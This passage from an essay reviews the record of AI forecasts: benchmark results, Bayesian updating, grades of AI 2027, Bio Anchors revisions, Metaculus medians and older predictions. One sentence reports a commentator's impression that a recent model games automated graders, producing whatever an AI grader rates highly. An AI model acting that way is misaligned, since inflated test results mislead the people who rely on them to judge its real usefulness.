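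FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organization that studies trends in AI. The problems can take a specialist days or longer. The 97.6% score, which the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported, is for a version that Epoch had corrected after finding errors. Errors in an answer key can cause correct solutions to be marked wrong, so the corrections may explain part of the rise from 5%, but they can't plausibly explain all of it.

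These results refute the prediction that such problems would remain out of reach for years. They don't refute the 76% in AAAI's survey, because that question was about AGI. Solving the puzzles is probably necessary for AGI but may not be sufficient.

AI systems do still lack some abilities. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the best model read analog clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a different weakness in the more recent GPT-6.2 Astra. He calls it highly intelligent but unwise, because it solves extremely hard problems but misjudges what the user wanted. He also says it seems very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. If he is right, its results on automatically graded tests will exaggerate how useful it is in ordinary work.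 But his judgment rests on his own impressions and those of other users, and he notes that some people like the model.

A short calculation shows how much the test scores should change a skeptic's mind. Suppose a respondent gave scaling a 20% chance of leading to AGI. The respondent thought there was a 90% chance of scores like these by late 2026 if scaling would eventually succeed, and a 60% chance if it wouldn't. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, the new chance is

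(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.27.

This respondent would still call success unlikely. Suppose another respondent also began at 20% but thought such scores had only a 10% chance of occurring while some idea was still missing. The same rule raises that person's estimate to 69%. The scores are therefore much stronger evidence for the second skeptic than for the first, and AAAI didn't ask its respondents which view they held.

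The scores also matter less because people disagree about whether scaling produced them. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, lists four drivers of recent progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Pretraining teaches a model to predict text. Reinforcement learning rewards it for correct solutions, and "test-time compute" lets it reason for longer before answering. "Scaffolding" is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through many steps. Todd regards agents as "the next stage of scaling". According to Smith's list of takeaways, the 2026 AI100 panel instead treats reasoning as a shift away from scaling.

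AAAI asked about scaling up "current AI approaches", which already included reinforcement learning and long reasoning. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model in September 2024, half a year before the report came out. Using far more of both is therefore scaling in the ordinary sense of the phrase. Adding a method that nobody had used by early 2025, such as a network that keeps learning permanently from each day's work, would not count. If "scaling up" means only pretraining larger networks on more text, however, much of the progress since 2025 came from something else, and the skeptics may have been right that scaling alone would not be enough.

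The second reading fits the wording better and makes the respondents' claim bolder, because the claim then covers everything companies were already doing. Even so, only the arrival of AGI from those methods could clearly refute it, and nothing could fully confirm it, since someone could always argue that a still larger system would have succeeded.

### The record of the safety-focused forecasters

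The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* attached dates and numbers to many of its claims, which made them easier to check. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that events in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The group later changed this to "more like 75%". The scenario was therefore too fast, as its authors' own median forecasts had implied.

The group published the story in April 2025, 32 months before December 2027. At a steady 75% of the predicted pace, the events set for December 2027 would happen about 43 months after publication, in November 2028. At 65%, they would happen after 49 months, in May 2029. A steady pace is a doubtful assumption, though, because in the story AI increasingly speeds up its own development.

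Some individual grades depend on the baseline. AI Futures Project found that METR's 80% time horizon for coding had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from its April 2025 model. But the graph it originally published contained an error, and the time horizon had grown at only 0.66 times the pace of that curve. A fair test uses what the forecasters published, so 0.66 is the right grade for the public prediction. The 1.04 figure is still useful for judging the underlying model.

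The scenario underestimated OpenAI's annualized revenue, which was about $20 billion rather than the predicted $18 billion. It overestimated how quickly OpenAI's valuation would grow, which rose from $300 billion to $500 billion by October 2025. The group graded its own predictions, as the IEEE Computer Society's team does, but outsiders can verify a revenue figure, unlike a letter grade such as a B-.

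An older forecast from the same community missed in the opposite direction. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when AGI would arrive by comparing the computing power needed to train it with various quantities from biology, such as the computation a brain performs over a lifetime. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that later calculations, which accounted for AI speeding up its own development, moved the median year from 2053 to 2043, and suggests that even 2043 now looks late. In 2025 John Crox separately compared forecasters' inputs with data from 2020 to 2025 and found that both Cotra and Tom Davidson, who built a related model, had underestimated how fast effective compute would grow each year.

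Critics can correct individual parts of a model that states its inputs, which they can't do with a panel's general impression that "AGI is still far off." If Cotra's growth rates are wrong, for example, a critic can replace them and keep the rest of her reasoning.

Forecasters who answered narrow questions one year ahead did fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared survey forecasts with results on five tests of AI. The median forecast was about right for two tests, fairly close for two more, and 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Based on the few dozen explanations that respondents gave, Epoch's writer suspected that many had relied on a feeling that the test was hard instead of extending the trend. Many also expected companies to be reluctant to publish high hacking scores, so part of the error was in predicting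 what companies would disclose.

The same survey's revenue forecasts were less accurate. Respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two, according to AI Futures Project.

FRI's forecasters have a record of underestimating AI too. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of earning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. LEAP, the institute's newer panel, has shown the same tendency, and FRI concluded in 2026 that its median expert was probably underestimating progress substantially. These misses are a reason to suspect that LEAP's median year for AGI is also too late, but only a moderate one, because people can be wrong about test scores and still be right that AGI requires much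 more than high scores.

On Metaculus, the forecast date for "weakly general" AI moved later between 2025 and 2026, and by July 2026 it stood at August 2028. A median year normally moves later as time passes without the event, so this change alone doesn't show that users thought they had been too optimistic. For example, a person who always sees a 29% chance of success in the coming year will always give a median about two years away, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. That person's date moves a year later every year even if nothing has changed their mind, so only a larger move is a sign of growing doubt.

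The question cannot be decided yet, and the date also depends on its four unusual requirements, one of which involves a 1984 video game. Test scores rose steeply over the same period, so the delay may have more to do with the lack of a single system built or tested for all four tasks than with slow progress.

Todd compared forecasts from a wider range of people with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd included his own figures for the end of 2026, which were also too low. He found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that readers should have expected anything a leader promised in six months to take six to 18 months. Because 18 months is three times as long as promised, "only slightly" is a generous description of their error.

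Naam's comparison with real work at OpenAI and Google supports the opposite conclusion about both *AI 2027* and METR's trend. He used little or no data from Anthropic, a leading company that had not released comparably detailed records.

Both can be right, because they compare forecasts with different things. A forecaster may underestimate next year's test scores and overestimate how many long, messy jobs AI can take over. Whether forecasters predicted progress that was too fast or too slow therefore depends on what is measured.

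### Predictions from before 2012

AI researchers had a poor reputation as forecasters long before AAAI convened its first panel. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. His statement passes most of the test because it has a date and a demanding standard. By 1985 it was plainly wrong.

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kaj Sotala, a researcher who worked on AI risk, studied the wider record of AI predictions in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). The collection they used went back to 1950 and included 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these put it 15 to 25 years away, which is close enough to make the subject seem urgent but far enough that the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check. They also tested a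 popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, but the data didn't support it.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked just like those of amateurs. AI Impacts later discovered that this rested on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. People who still cite the paper to show that expertise is useless in forecasting AI are relying on a result that both have given up. The finding that predictions cluster at 15 to 25 years ahead does not depend on the comparison between experts and amateurs.

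Some recent surveys fall in the same range. The median in AI Impacts' latest survey was 18 years away when researchers answered, and the LEAP experts' conditional median was 24 years away. These answers don't seem to come from a habit of saying "about twenty years", because a habit would have kept the wait roughly constant, and it was 45 years in AI Impacts' first survey.
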